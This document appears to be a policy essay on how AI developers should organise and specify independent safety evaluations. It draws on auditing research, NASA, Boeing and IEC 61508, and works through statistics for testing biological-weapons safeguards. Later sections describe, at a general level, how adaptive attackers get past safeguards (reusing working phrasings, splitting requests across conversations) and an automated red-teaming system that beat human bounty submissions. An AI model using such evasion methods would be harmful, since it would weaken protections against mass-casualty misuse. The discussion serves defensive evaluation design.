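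Abbott and colleagues found support for the idea that internal auditors need both competence and independence to monitor financial reporting effectively, with the effect of each depending on the other. Earlier research had added such qualities into a single score, with mixed results. Adding them assumes that a very skilled team can make up for a lack of independence. In the newer model, they work more like numbers multiplied together, so a team with almost none of one gets little benefit from the other.

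Abbott and colleagues had good reason not to rely on the formal reporting line. In earlier work, 96% of chief internal auditors had agreed that they reported to the audit committee, so the reporting line could not be used to distinguish strong teams from weak ones. The researchers also suggest that the arrangement may be ceremonial in some companies.

They also identified two other threats to independence, both of which AI developers could easily create. Some companies use internal audit as a training ground for future managers, which gives auditors a reason to please the people they hope to join. A developer that rotates staff between its evaluation and model teams would gain knowledge but give evaluators the same incentive. The other threat is heavy use of an outside provider, which can make in-house auditors worry about their jobs. A developer that hires outside testers to strengthen its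 evaluations could therefore make its own evaluators more cautious about upsetting managers, unless it makes clear that it isn't replacing them.

This study is the most systematic evidence cited here, but it shows only an association, among companies that chose their own arrangements. A well-run company might have good auditors and honest accounts without one causing the other. Hourly pay is also a rough measure of competence. The general finding probably applies to AI, since an evaluator must both find a problem and be willing to report it, but the size of the effect in accounting is not a reliable guide to its size in AI.

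### Lessons from banking, NASA and Boeing

Robert Kaplan and Anette Mikes compared ways of organising risk work in *Managing Risks*, a 2012 Harvard Business Review article. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds spacecraft for NASA, independent experts challenged the project engineers' designs periodically, which was enough because a space mission's risks change slowly. A bank's risks can change with a single deal, so JP Morgan's private bank placed risk managers beside the investment staff and had them report both to the managers of those staff and to a central risk function. Kaplan and Mikes warned that such risk managers may come to identify with the business and help make deals instead of questioning them.

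These descriptions of companies did not measure which arrangement prevented more losses, but the reasoning applies well to AI. A model in training can change from week to week, like a bank's investments, so evaluators need to be nearby. A release decision is made at a particular moment and can wait for someone from outside the project to examine the evidence.

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows what can happen when safety staff have access to a project but depend on it for funding. Foam struck the shuttle's wing during launch in January 2003, and the damage caused the shuttle to break up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff depended largely on the shuttle programme for funding, which weakened their position as independent advisers. Safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam but offered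 no independent challenge. The board recommended that NASA headquarters take direct authority over the programme's safety organisation and fund it separately. It also called for an engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost.

Some Boeing employees have done certification work on behalf of the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They know the aircraft well, but Boeing pays them. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, a committee of the House of Representatives investigated the aircraft's approval. Its 2020 report cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of respondents who did this work perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An expert panel convened by the FAA found in 2024 that Boeing's later reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference, but still allowed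 retaliation through decisions about matters such as pay.

Accident investigators have the benefit of hindsight, and a survey of perceived pressure doesn't show how often pressure changed a technical finding. Neither case shows how much safer a separate team would make an AI developer. But in both, the people responsible for safety were close to the work, and the investigators criticised who controlled their funding or careers. This supports something like IEEE's integrated form, in which checkers work beside the developers but someone else manages and funds them.

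### What happens when the chances multiply

A test protects people only if someone finds the flaw, reports it in full and gets the company to act. Knowledge and access help a team find flaws, independence helps it report them, and influence helps it persuade the company to act. The figures below are invented to show how weakness at one step can offset strength at another. Each is the chance that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps did.

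| Team | Finds the flaw | Reports it in full | Company acts on the report | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the model team | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Separate from it | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.225 |

Out of 1,000 serious flaws, the close team finds 800, reports 400 in full and gets 280 fixed. The separate team finds 500, reports 450 in full and gets 225 fixed. The close team gets 55 more flaws fixed, but the separate team would do better if the close team's chance of fully reporting a flaw it had found fell from 0.5 to below about 0.4.

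A developer could also use both teams, and the benefit would depend on how often they succeed on the same flaws. If the separate team's 225 flaws were all among the close team's 280, the combined chance of success would still be 0.28, and the company would have paid for a second team without fixing anything extra. If their successes were statistically independent, the chance that both fail on a flaw would be 0.72 × 0.775, or about 0.56, so the combined chance of success would be about 0.44. If they never succeeded on the same flaw, it would be 0.505, but a developer would be unwise to count on that.

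*Conservative bounds for the pfd* discusses an earlier argument among engineers about this kind of calculation, for a protection system with two channels. The "pfd" is the probability that a system fails when needed. The claimed pfds were 1 in 10,000 for one channel and 1 in 100 for the other, which multiply to one in a million, exactly the requirement. Supporters of the calculation believed that the two figures were cautious enough to cover any tendency of the channels to fail together. The paper objects that this offsets caution about each channel against optimism about their joint failures, which are very different things.

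The same caution applies to two evaluation teams whose members use the same public tests and have the same ideas about how attackers behave. A developer can check for overlap by giving both teams a model with 20 planted flaws and not letting them compare notes. At the invented rates, the close team would find 16 and the separate team 10. If their discoveries were independent, the teams would have about eight flaws in common. If the close team also found all ten of the separate team's flaws, the developer should change who is on the separate team or what it looks for. But 20 flaws is a small sample, and planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

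Changing how one team works can be as effective as adding another. Suppose letting the close team send its findings straight to the person deciding on release raised its chance of reporting fully from 0.5 to 0.8. Its overall chance would rise to about 0.45, slightly more than the two original teams achieve together when their successes are independent. Giving the separate team the close team's access might raise its chance of finding a flaw to 0.8 and its overall chance to 0.36. The real figures are unknown, but a developer can look for its weakest step by tracing past findings from discovery to repair.

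### More separation when the harm could be greater

The example treats every flaw alike, but missing one that could kill thousands of people is much worse than missing one that gives a customer the wrong refund. IEC 61508 requires more independence as the possible harm increases. The standard covers systems such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high.

IEC defines three levels of independence. An independent person is separate from the activities under assessment and has no direct responsibility for them. An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for those activities. An independent organisation is separate "by management and other resources" from the organisations responsible. The 1997 text links these to four levels of harm:

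| Typical consequence of failure | Minimum for a familiar, simple design | Minimum for a new or complex design |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | Person | Person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Person | Department |
| Several deaths | Department | Organisation |
| Very many deaths | Organisation | Organisation |

Little experience with similar designs, greater complexity, new technology and a lack of standard features all favour the higher level. A developer that chooses a lower level than the standard recommends must write down why. A parallel table covers safety integrity levels, which run from 1 to 4 and express how reliable a protective system has to be. *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page by the industrial automation company Yokogawa, quotes that table from the 2010 edition, with the same three levels of independence.

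Two AI examples show how the scale might work. Williams and Scurrell describe a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old in 2021 to touch a coin to a live plug. Such advice could kill one person, so an independent person might be enough to assess a minor update to the assistant. A separate department would be better for a new kind of assistant. A model that might help someone start an epidemic belongs in the bottom row, where the standard recommends an independent organisation even if the design is familiar.

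The IEC allows an independent organisation to be a group within the same company, if the group has the right skills and its management and other resources are separate from those of the main developers. An AI developer's internal evaluation team could therefore meet the strictest level if it had its own management and budget. A team whose managers also run research, as at OpenAI since the July 2026 reorganisation, would find it hard to meet that definition. A small company, on the other hand, may need to hire an outside organisation even to get an independent person or department.

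Developers should settle how independent an evaluation team will be before they know how dangerous the model will be. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) warns that many organisations discover late in a project that their assessors aren't independent enough, when those assessors are already part of the delivery team and the reporting lines are fixed. Intertek sells independent assessments, so it benefits from this advice, but AI developers have an extra reason to follow it. A model can cross a danger threshold during training, so a team that was independent enough at the start may not be by the end. It's safer to base the team's independence on the most dangerous model the developer might plausibly end up with.

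The standard was not written for advanced AI. Lundteigen says that the 2010 edition does not permit AI in safety systems, partly because nobody can review a trained model's behaviour the way they review ordinary code. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the British standards body BSI's page for the draft third edition, says that the draft extends the scope to some classes of AI software, one of them only with additional requirements. It also says that the standard sets few requirements for deliberate attacks, which are a major concern for AI evaluators. The levels of independence reflect agreement among engineers, and no figures show how many accidents each level prevents. A developer can borrow the idea of matching independence to harm, but can't claim that this makes its model compliant.

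### Choosing for the three judgements

Besides severity, the developer has to consider what each judgement is for. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), guidance from an industry group, explains how the standard distinguishes between checks. Verification compares each stage of the work with its requirements, and validation does the same for the finished system. An assessment judges whether the system is safe enough, including whether the specification contained the right requirements. An audit checks whether people followed suitable procedures, not whether the system is safe.

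The next edition may make the required independence depend on this distinction. The draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has separate tables of minimum independence for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment together. IEC (2026) lists November 13, 2026 as the closing date for the vote, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

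An AI developer should decide how independent each judgement needs to be by considering how much damage a wrongly reassuring answer could do, whether a later check could still catch the mistake, and which step between finding a problem and acting on it is most likely to fail. The answers differ for finding faults during training, measuring risk for a release decision, and checking that the company followed its rules.

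**Finding faults during training** calls for evaluators who work closely with the engineers. The priority is to find faults early and get them repaired, and evaluators do both better when they know the engineers and the model. If an evaluator misses a fault at this stage, others may still find it before release. Engineers usually want the report because they have time to fix the problem, so evaluators face less pressure to tone it down. An independent person within the same team is usually enough, as long as nobody is the only tester of their own work.

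Findings that could affect the release should be an exception. Suppose an evaluator working with the model team discovers that an unfinished model gives expert help with a dangerous pathogen. The engineers need to know so they can work on the problem, but the finding may also mean that the model has crossed a threshold in the safety framework, so the evaluator should report it at the same time to someone outside the model team's reporting line. Otherwise the engineers might make the model refuse the question and treat the matter as closed, even though a determined user might still be able to extract the knowledge.

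**Measuring risk for release** calls for more independence, with the same access. A wrongly reassuring result may be the last one before the public gets the model, and a developer that publishes the model's parameters can't take them back. The results can also cost the company money, so the pressure on what evaluators report is strongest here. Someone outside the model team should control the evaluators' budget, priorities and careers, and the evaluators should choose their own methods, including held-out tests. They still need the training details, time with the engineers and a version of the model with its refusals removed. In the invented example, a separate team with the close team's access succeeds 36% of the time, and the close team 28%.

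Independence can then increase with the possible harm. For a model whose worst likely failure is an offensive answer, a colleague from another project could do the measurement. For one that could help someone kill large numbers of people, the developer needs an internal group with fully separate management and resources, or an outside organisation. The internal group will usually know more, but outsiders are less exposed to the company's power over pay and promotion. Using both is reasonable for the most dangerous models, provided the developer has checked that they don't just find the same things.

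**Checking that the company followed its rules** calls for the most separation, even when the potential harm is modest. Suppose the safety framework requires evaluators to test every new model for two weeks with its refusals removed. An auditor can check whether they did by looking at access records, test logs and dates. This takes less day-to-day contact with the model team than the other work, so the developer loses little by choosing an auditor from outside that team. The auditor should also be outside the evaluation team, because some of the rules apply to the evaluators, who may have cut the testing short themselves.

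The auditor still needs enough technical skill to recognise a test that satisfies the wording of a rule without serving its purpose. If the framework requires a biology test, a quiz on school-level biology might technically count, and internal audit staff with no AI experience could approve it. Abbott and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of failure is likely when auditors are independent but lack competence. The developer could have the audit staff work with a specialist who took no part in the original tests. But the auditor's approval should not be read as a judgement that the model is safe, since a company can follow all its own rules and still have chosen the wrong tests.

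A small developer may not have enough people to assign these jobs to separate teams. If it has four evaluators, they could work alongside the model team for most of the year, and the developer could pay an outside organisation to measure the most serious risks before release. A different outside firm could check compliance with the rules. This costs money and means teaching outsiders about the model, but otherwise the same four people would have to find the faults, measure the risks that remain and certify that they did both properly.

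## Writing requirements that leave the procedure to the team

Once a developer has decided who should make each judgement, it can give those people a bounded requirement, which fixes what they must show, by when and to whom, and leaves them to devise the procedure. Evaluators usually know more about a given model than the staff who write company-wide rules, so they are better placed to choose the steps of a test. The staff who write the rules still need to specify what a team must show, because if they stated only an aim, nobody could tell whether the team had achieved it.

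### One aim written three ways

Suppose a developer wants a safeguard that stops people from getting help with biological weapons. Its central staff could write a bare principle: "Safeguards against biological misuse must be robust." A team that tried ten prompts and a team that attacked the model for a month could both truthfully claim to have followed it.

The central staff could prescribe a procedure instead: "Run the 300 prompts in the company's biology file once each, score the answers with the standard script, and pass the safeguard only if it stops them all." Anyone can check whether a team followed this procedure and compare its results with another team's. But the procedure goes out of date when attackers invent a trick that isn't in the file. It also suits some products badly. A team testing a voice assistant could comply by typing in the prompts, without ever speaking to the assistant.

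The same aim might be written as a bounded requirement: "At least ten working days before the release decision, show with 95% confidence that the safeguard fails on under 1% of attempts drawn from the agreed class of biological-weapons requests. Send the report simultaneously to the head of safety and the person deciding on release. Keep every attempt, response and score for three years." This wording allows the voice team to use spoken attempts.

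The central staff have to fix five things:

| What the centre fixes | In the example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The risk | Help with biological weapons, in an agreed class of requests | The team tests a related harm that is easier to measure |
| The standard of evidence | Failure on under 1% of attempts, with 95% confidence | Ten polite prompts count as a test |
| The deadline | Ten working days before the release decision | The report arrives when nobody can act on it |
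| The recipient | The head of safety and the person deciding on release | A manager holds the report back or softens it |
| The record | Every attempt, response and score, for three years | Nobody can check the result or repeat the test |

The team chooses the tasks, the tools, the attackers and the sampling. It might pay biologists to write attempts by hand, or use another language model to generate thousands of them. But some choices that seem procedural change what the result means. A safeguard might stop nearly every request in English and far fewer in Portuguese, so "1% of attempts" means little until someone fixes the mix of languages and topics. The central staff should set that mix and let the team decide how to draw attempts from it. If the staff are unsure whether to fix a detail, they can ask whether two teams that chose differently would still be measuring the same thing.

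Developers also need to keep the names in their rules up to date. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* listed the head of preparedness among the people who could propose changes to it. By August, the company was publicly denying that it had disbanded the Preparedness team. A developer should check the recipients named in its rules after every reorganisation, so that an evaluator with an urgent finding doesn't have to work out who has taken over a post.

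### How existing rules divide the two

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is the company's internal rulebook for building AI products. In introducing the second version, Microsoft (2022) said it wrote the Standard because product teams needed "concrete and actionable guidance" on what the company's six AI principles meant. As Microsoft describes it, this version divides each principle into goals, which are outcomes that teams must try to secure. The goals for accountability, for example, include impact assessment and human oversight. Each goal has requirements, which are steps that teams must take, and Microsoft matches these with tools and practices that can help teams meet them.

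Microsoft has since rebuilt the Standard, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part. Core requirements now apply at every layer of the technology (models, the platforms developers build on, and finished applications). Scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as the most advanced models or AI agents, and Microsoft can update one when a new risk appears without rewriting the rest.

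One set of scenario requirements, a policy on sensitive interactions, covers products that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. It requires techniques to prevent the AI from behaving as if it were human, and sets boundaries to help users avoid "emotional entanglement". This identifies the harm and lets teams choose their techniques. But unless a team also knew how much entanglement is too much and how to measure it, the requirement would work only as a general principle.

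Microsoft leaves much of the routine assessment of its products to the product teams, which use central guidance. Central teams carry out adversarial testing and measurement for high-impact technologies and uses, and the central AI Red Team completed more than 100 operations in the latest year. The central teams therefore do more of the testing when mistakes could do more damage, much as IEC 61508 requires more independent assessment when the possible harm is greater.

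Microsoft employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and an automated system then shows them which requirements apply. This saves time, but a team could avoid the requirements for agents by describing its agent as a search feature before testing starts. Microsoft has added quality controls to check that the assessments fit the products. Any developer that sorts its models this way needs similar checks.

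The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Measure 1.3 of its *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for regular assessments to involve independent assessors, internal experts "who did not serve as front-line developers", or both. This sets a minimum level of technical independence. Because either group is enough, a developer can use only its own staff, who could still report to the head of the model team. "Involved" could mean anything from designing the tests to commenting on a draft.

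NIST doesn't set a deadline, a pass mark or a recipient in Measure 1.3, and it warns that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist". *Measure*, in NIST's companion playbook, goes further, though it is also voluntary. It suggests using separate testing teams and assessing testers' "independence and stature", including whether they have enough resources. To turn Measure 1.3 into a bounded requirement, a developer could write: "Two people who took no part in training the model must choose the test tasks, and both must sign the report ten working days before the release decision."

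NIST is revising the framework. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told the agency in a July 2025 plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those topics are unrelated to the separation of assessors from developers, but anyone copying Measure 1.3 into a company rule should check the new edition.

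Developers' safety frameworks tend to define a risk more precisely than the evidence needed to show that a model poses it. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, approves the account of how the harm could happen. OpenAI leaves the choice of test to the team, writing that "our team develops or adopts evaluations" to show when a model may have reached a threshold.

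OpenAI's newer framework, which explains how the company meets laws in California and the European Union, gives more detail about the evidence. Before deployment, evaluators compare the model's scores with levels OpenAI set in advance. A low score can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it. OpenAI therefore also considers evidence such as expert red teaming before making "a holistic judgment".

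Developers have good reason not to let one score decide, since a test can be faulty or too easy. But a team working under this rule can't know in advance what evidence will be enough, and two groups of leaders could interpret the same scores differently. A developer could keep this discretion but limit it by requiring anyone who departs from what the score indicates to explain why in writing before the release decision. OpenAI already documents why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, including which foreseeable changes could undermine that justification.

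*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards describe the kinds of protection to build but generally don't specify the "level of assurance", meaning how sure a team must be that the protections work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, so the objection may not apply to the next version.

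Vague standards are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its framework used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Many frameworks also used "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps such as pausing development.

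These scores measure written commitments, and a company may test more strictly than its public framework requires. It may also have a legal reason to keep that framework vague. Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a precise commitment is easier to violate than a vague one. But this shouldn't stop the developer from giving its evaluation team a more exact internal version.

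### The 1% requirement in practice

The bounded requirement about biological weapons sets an exact standard of evidence, which two hypothetical teams meet using different procedures. The chat team, which tests a chatbot, pays biologists to write 300 attempts by hand, drawing the language and topic of each at random from the agreed mix. The safeguard stops all 300. The coding team, which tests a programming assistant, uses a language model to generate 700 attempts from the same mix, and the safeguard fails on two.

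A result of no failures in 300 doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of stopping all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The team finds the highest failure rate p compatible with the result at 95% confidence by solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives about 0.99%.

The coding team has to allow for zero, one or two failures, so it solves a longer equation:

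(1 − p)^700 + 700p(1 − p)^699 + 244,650p²(1 − p)^698 = 0.05

The answer is about 0.90%. Both teams comply, though one saw failures and the other saw none. Each still has to report any failures so that engineers can fix them.

Each team chooses how many attempts to run, and that choice affects its chance of failing the test. With 300 attempts, a single failure pushes the upper bound above 1%, so a safeguard that fails once in every 1,000 attempts would still fail the test about a quarter of the time. With 700 attempts and up to two failures allowed, the same safeguard would pass about 97% of the time. By running 300 attempts, the chat team saves money on biologists but is more likely to have to explain a bad result.

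But each team must choose its number of attempts before it starts. Suppose evaluators run 299 attempts and pass the safeguard if they see no failures. Otherwise they continue to 473 and pass it if they have seen only one, then to 628 and pass it if they have seen only two. Each of these tests meets the standard on its own, but a safeguard with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass one of them about 9% of the time, above the intended limit of 5%. The central staff should therefore require teams to register the sample size and stopping rule in advance, or to use a calculation that accounts for checking the results more than once.

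The arithmetic also assumes the attempts are independent. If the biologists had written 30 requests and paraphrased each one ten times, the safeguard might treat all ten versions of a request alike. In the worst case, the team would have only 30 separate pieces of evidence, and the upper bound would be about 9.5%.

Scoring mistakes can also hide failures. If the chat team's scorer recognises only three out of four dangerous answers, a test that records no failures is compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.3%. Many teams use a language model as the scorer because reading hundreds of answers takes a long time. Microsoft's researchers have found significant validity gaps in this kind of scoring and in common red-teaming metrics. A requirement with a numerical pass mark should therefore make the team check a sample of its scores against an expert's.

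### Why neither figure covers an attacker who adapts

The teams estimated how often the safeguard fails on attempts drawn at random from a fixed class. Real attackers instead look at what the safeguard blocked, change their approach and try again, and they need to succeed only once.

Persistence alone can greatly increase the chance of getting past a safeguard. If a safeguard fails on 0.5% of attempts, someone who makes 500 independent attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

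The problem is worse when attackers can learn which requests work. If the agreed class consists of 1,000 equally likely phrasings of a request, and the safeguard always fails on five of them and never on the rest, its failure rate is again 0.5%. But an attacker who finds one of the five can use it every time and post it online for others. Attackers can also use methods outside the class, such as splitting a request across several conversations when the class contains only single messages. Running 10,000 more attempts from the same class would give a more precise estimate of the failure rate, but it would not address reuse, sharing or attacks from outside the class.

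The central staff need a different standard of evidence for adaptive attackers. They can specify the attackers' skills, time and access, let them adapt as they learn, and ask for a report of their most serious success. For example, the rule could require that three experienced attackers, with 40 hours each and unlimited attempts, fail to get a working answer to any of eight dangerous questions. The result would support claims about attackers of about that strength more than claims about stronger ones.

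Anthropic set itself a requirement closer to this one in February 2026. It already ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find ways past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its safety targets, the company wanted an internal method of attack at least as good as all the bounty's participants together. It specified the risk, people getting past the filters for chemical and biological weapons, and set a deadline of January 1, 2027. It also required a report comparing the internal findings with the outsiders'. Anthropic expected to rely on automation but left the method open, calling it "a research problem".

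The company says it met the goal on October 6, 2026. Its automated system attacked three generations of biological weapons filters, using eight questions from the bounty. It beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter, and matched it in the other. The system needed one to two days, compared with weeks or months for the bounties.

This is an impressive result, and comparing the best attacks gives a better picture of what a determined adversary could do than an average failure rate would. It also shows why the goal's wording matters. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison Anthropic describes covers only biological ones. Anthropic also judged for itself whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which was the standard. It plans to publish a fuller account. A stricter requirement would have fixed the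 questions for both kinds of weapon at the start and named someone outside the red team to judge the comparison.

### How bounded requirements fail

A team that chooses its own method can choose a weak one. Under pressure, it can pick a test because the test gives a pass, perhaps after trying several. Suppose a safeguard's failure rate is exactly at the 1% limit, and the safeguard has a 5% chance of passing any one test. If the team runs four independent tests and reports the best result, the chance of reporting a pass rises to almost 19%. Warning signs include a test that no model has ever failed, a change of method soon after a bad result, and a report that doesn't explain why the team chose its test.

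One remedy is to have someone outside the model team approve the method before anyone sees the results. The approver should ask whether the test could expose a bad safeguard. A good way to find out is to run the test with the safeguard switched off. If the test still records few dangerous answers, it is too weak to use. The team should also record the methods it rejected, as NIST recommends that organisations document "considered but unused metrics".

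If the approver accepts only familiar methods, teams will learn to copy whatever was accepted last time, and prior approval can turn into a prescribed procedure. The developer can limit this by giving the approver three working days to answer and requiring them to cite the part of the requirement that a refused method would not meet.

Local methods also produce **results that nobody can compare**. The chatbot faced attempts written by biologists, while the programming assistant faced attempts written by a language model, which may have been easier to stop. The upper bounds of 0.90% for the assistant and 0.99% for the chatbot therefore don't show that the assistant has the better safeguard. A falling failure rate is just as hard to interpret if the team changed its attackers at the same time, and so is a company-wide average of results from different tests.

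Every team could run a small common test of the same 50 held-out attempts, with the same scoring rules, alongside its own larger test. The common test could not replace the larger one, because even if a safeguard stopped all 50 attempts, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 5.8%. But a large difference between two products would give the company a reason to investigate, and repeating the test would help it see changes over time.

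The problem is harder to solve between companies. Microsoft wrote in *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), "We cannot meaningfully assess progress if every organization measures AI risks differently." It is helping the industry group MLCommons expand AILuminate, a set of shared tests, to cover areas such as how well models resist attempts to get past their safeguards. A public test is useful for comparison, but developers can train their models to do well on it. Within a company, the central staff can replace some of the 50 attempts each year and keep the rest secret.

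A team can also produce **paperwork without serious testing**. It sends a report on time with every heading filled in, and nobody checks how well the model was tested. Warning signs include sentences reused from the last model's report, a description of a version the company didn't release, and logs of a test that took only ten minutes. It is also a bad sign if nobody can name a decision or repair that followed from any of the team's reports.

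The record makes this easier to catch. The recipient can pick 20 attempts at random, ask someone outside the team to rerun them on the same version of the model, and compare the answers with the scores in the report. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so one mismatch proves little, but several would justify a closer look. Keeping the report short also helps. The central staff should cut the forms if a team spends two days testing and two weeks filling them in.

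Another of Anthropic's 2026 goals required the company to check a representative sample of its training data against the document that sets out how its models should behave. The checks found nothing that existing reviews were not already catching, so the company stopped running them routinely and retired the goal in October. Dropping a redundant check frees people for more useful work, but a check can also find nothing because it isn't sensitive enough. Before retiring one, a developer can plant a few known faults in the material and see whether the check finds them.

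## Whether local freedom improves adoption and shared learning

Supporters of letting each team devise its own procedure tend to claim both that teams will follow a rule more faithfully this way and that the company will learn more when its teams work differently. One claim could be true without the other. Teams might run their own tests conscientiously for years while nobody compared the results, and a company could learn a lot from variations that its central staff designed and assigned to teams.

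### Why freedom might help

Local freedom could improve adoption because teams can choose procedures that suit their product and existing tools, and so take less effort to follow. People may also work harder on a plan they wrote, and be less likely to dismiss it as someone else's paperwork.

Teams whose products closely resemble the one the central staff had in mind can show whether ownership matters as well as fit. If only fit matters, these teams should follow a prescribed procedure as faithfully as one they wrote. If ownership matters too, they should put more effort into their own.

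The argument that local freedom improves shared learning is that a company can compare the results of teams using different methods. If one team pays biologists to attack a safeguard and another uses a language model, the company can learn which method finds more faults per week of work, and other teams can copy it. If every team uses the same procedure, the company can't learn what a different one would have found.

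A developer with twenty product teams could test both claims by randomly assigning ten to devise their own procedures while the other ten followed a prescribed one. The adoption claim would fail if the free teams ran the required tests no more often or thoroughly than the others, or ran more tests only because they had picked easier ones. The learning claim would fail if the free teams were no better at finding planted faults a year later, or if the best methods had not spread beyond the teams that invented them.

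Better adoption can make up for a weaker test, but only up to a point. Suppose a company has 20 teams whose products each have the same number of serious faults. If 12 teams properly run a prescribed test that finds 60% of these faults, the company finds 36% of the total. If 18 teams instead run their own tests, which find 45% on average, the company finds about 41%. The prescribed test would be better if the teams' own tests found less than 40%. These figures are invented, and a developer would have to measure its own.

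No published study appears to have made this comparison among AI evaluation teams. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China, but they studied how organisations affect the work in general. A direct test would also need an agreed way to score the teams, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that red teaming still has no agreed assessment criteria.

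### What responsible-AI staff have reported

The nearest evidence from AI companies comes from interviews conducted between 2019 and 2022 with people working on responsible AI, a term covering fairness, accountability and similar concerns. They mostly dealt with different harms from those in a safety framework, but they similarly had to get engineers with a launch date to run tests that might delay it.

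For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. Fifteen interviewees had official responsible-AI roles, and most of these said they benefited from being able to shape their own role to suit the situation. This gives some support to the argument from fit, although they were describing freedom to shape their jobs rather than to choose tests.

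The same interviewees often complained that nobody was accountable for the work. Eleven of the 26 were volunteering their time, and some had trouble getting credit for it in their performance reviews. At a few organisations with newer practices, people valued processes that held teams to their promises. So these staff wanted flexibility in how they worked but also wanted the company to follow up.

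Rakova and colleagues' interviews offer little support for the claim that local freedom improves shared learning, because the interviewees' employers had plenty of local variation but few ways to learn from it. Interviewees said information spread through personal relationships. When asked to describe an ideal future, they imagined a solution found in one team spreading quickly through the company's training and compliance channels.

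For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked mainly on responsible AI or had studied it. Ethics staff relied on persuasion because they lacked formal requirements and the authority to insist on changes. They worked closely with product teams that were interested and sometimes gave up on those that weren't, so whether anyone dealt with a problem depended on who happened to be on the team.

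A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team. "Each team has its own standards and procedures," he said, and ethical problems "rarely surface". Yet academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. One interview can't show how common this is, but it shows that a manager can cite local procedures as a reason to avoid outside scrutiny.

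Engineers didn't always want more freedom. When ethics staff recommended software for checking fairness, engineers asked what score they had to reach: "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often nobody could answer. These engineers wanted someone else to set the standard of evidence, as central staff do in a bounded requirement.

Researchers have also watched people use uniform fairness software. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) gave practitioners data on about 650 students in Portuguese secondary schools and asked them to build a model to help teachers decide who needed tutoring. The practitioners then tried two toolkits, from Microsoft and IBM, while thinking aloud. Ten of the eleven people who completed the study said that a toolkit had to fit into their existing way of working before their workplace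 would adopt it.

But people can also make a tool fit by changing the problem. Seven participants had planned to predict a number, such as a student's grade, but five of them switched to sorting cases into categories after finding that the toolkits worked better for that. The new version of the problem might have been a good one, but they chose it because the software supported it. A company that measured success by counting how many teams used the toolkit would have recorded five successes without learning that the problem had been changed to suit the tool.

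Participants also made similar mistakes when they were free to choose their own method. Nine assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of these tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive features. This can make the results less fair because other information in the data may stand in for the missing feature, which none of the seven considered. Letting people choose their own method therefore doesn't guarantee much variety, since they may all have learned the same mistake.

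Most participants later copied code directly from the toolkits' examples. In a separate survey, 14 of 24 practitioners said they would look for the fastest solution when they met a fairness problem at work. These findings suggest that a well-chosen example could strongly influence teams even if no rule required them to follow it.

All three studies were small, and their participants may not have been typical. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements. None of the studies compared how faithfully teams with different amounts of freedom followed rules. They give some reason to think fit affects adoption, but they also suggest that teams with broad freedom and nobody to answer to will often do very little.

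### Rules that make firms write their own plans

Environmental regulation provides a larger test. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes rules that target how a firm manages its risks. Under Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme, managers must assess possible accidents, write an emergency plan, train employees and decide how to inform the surrounding community. The programme doesn't require any particular safety technology or level of performance.

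Fourteen US states adopted a version of this idea for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Each factory had to review its production and develop its own goals and procedures for reducing risk. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) compared manufacturing plants under such rules with those elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 plants. Plants that had to write plans made larger cuts in the total pounds of toxic chemicals they released, and were more likely to reduce pollution at the source, for example by changing a process to create less waste.

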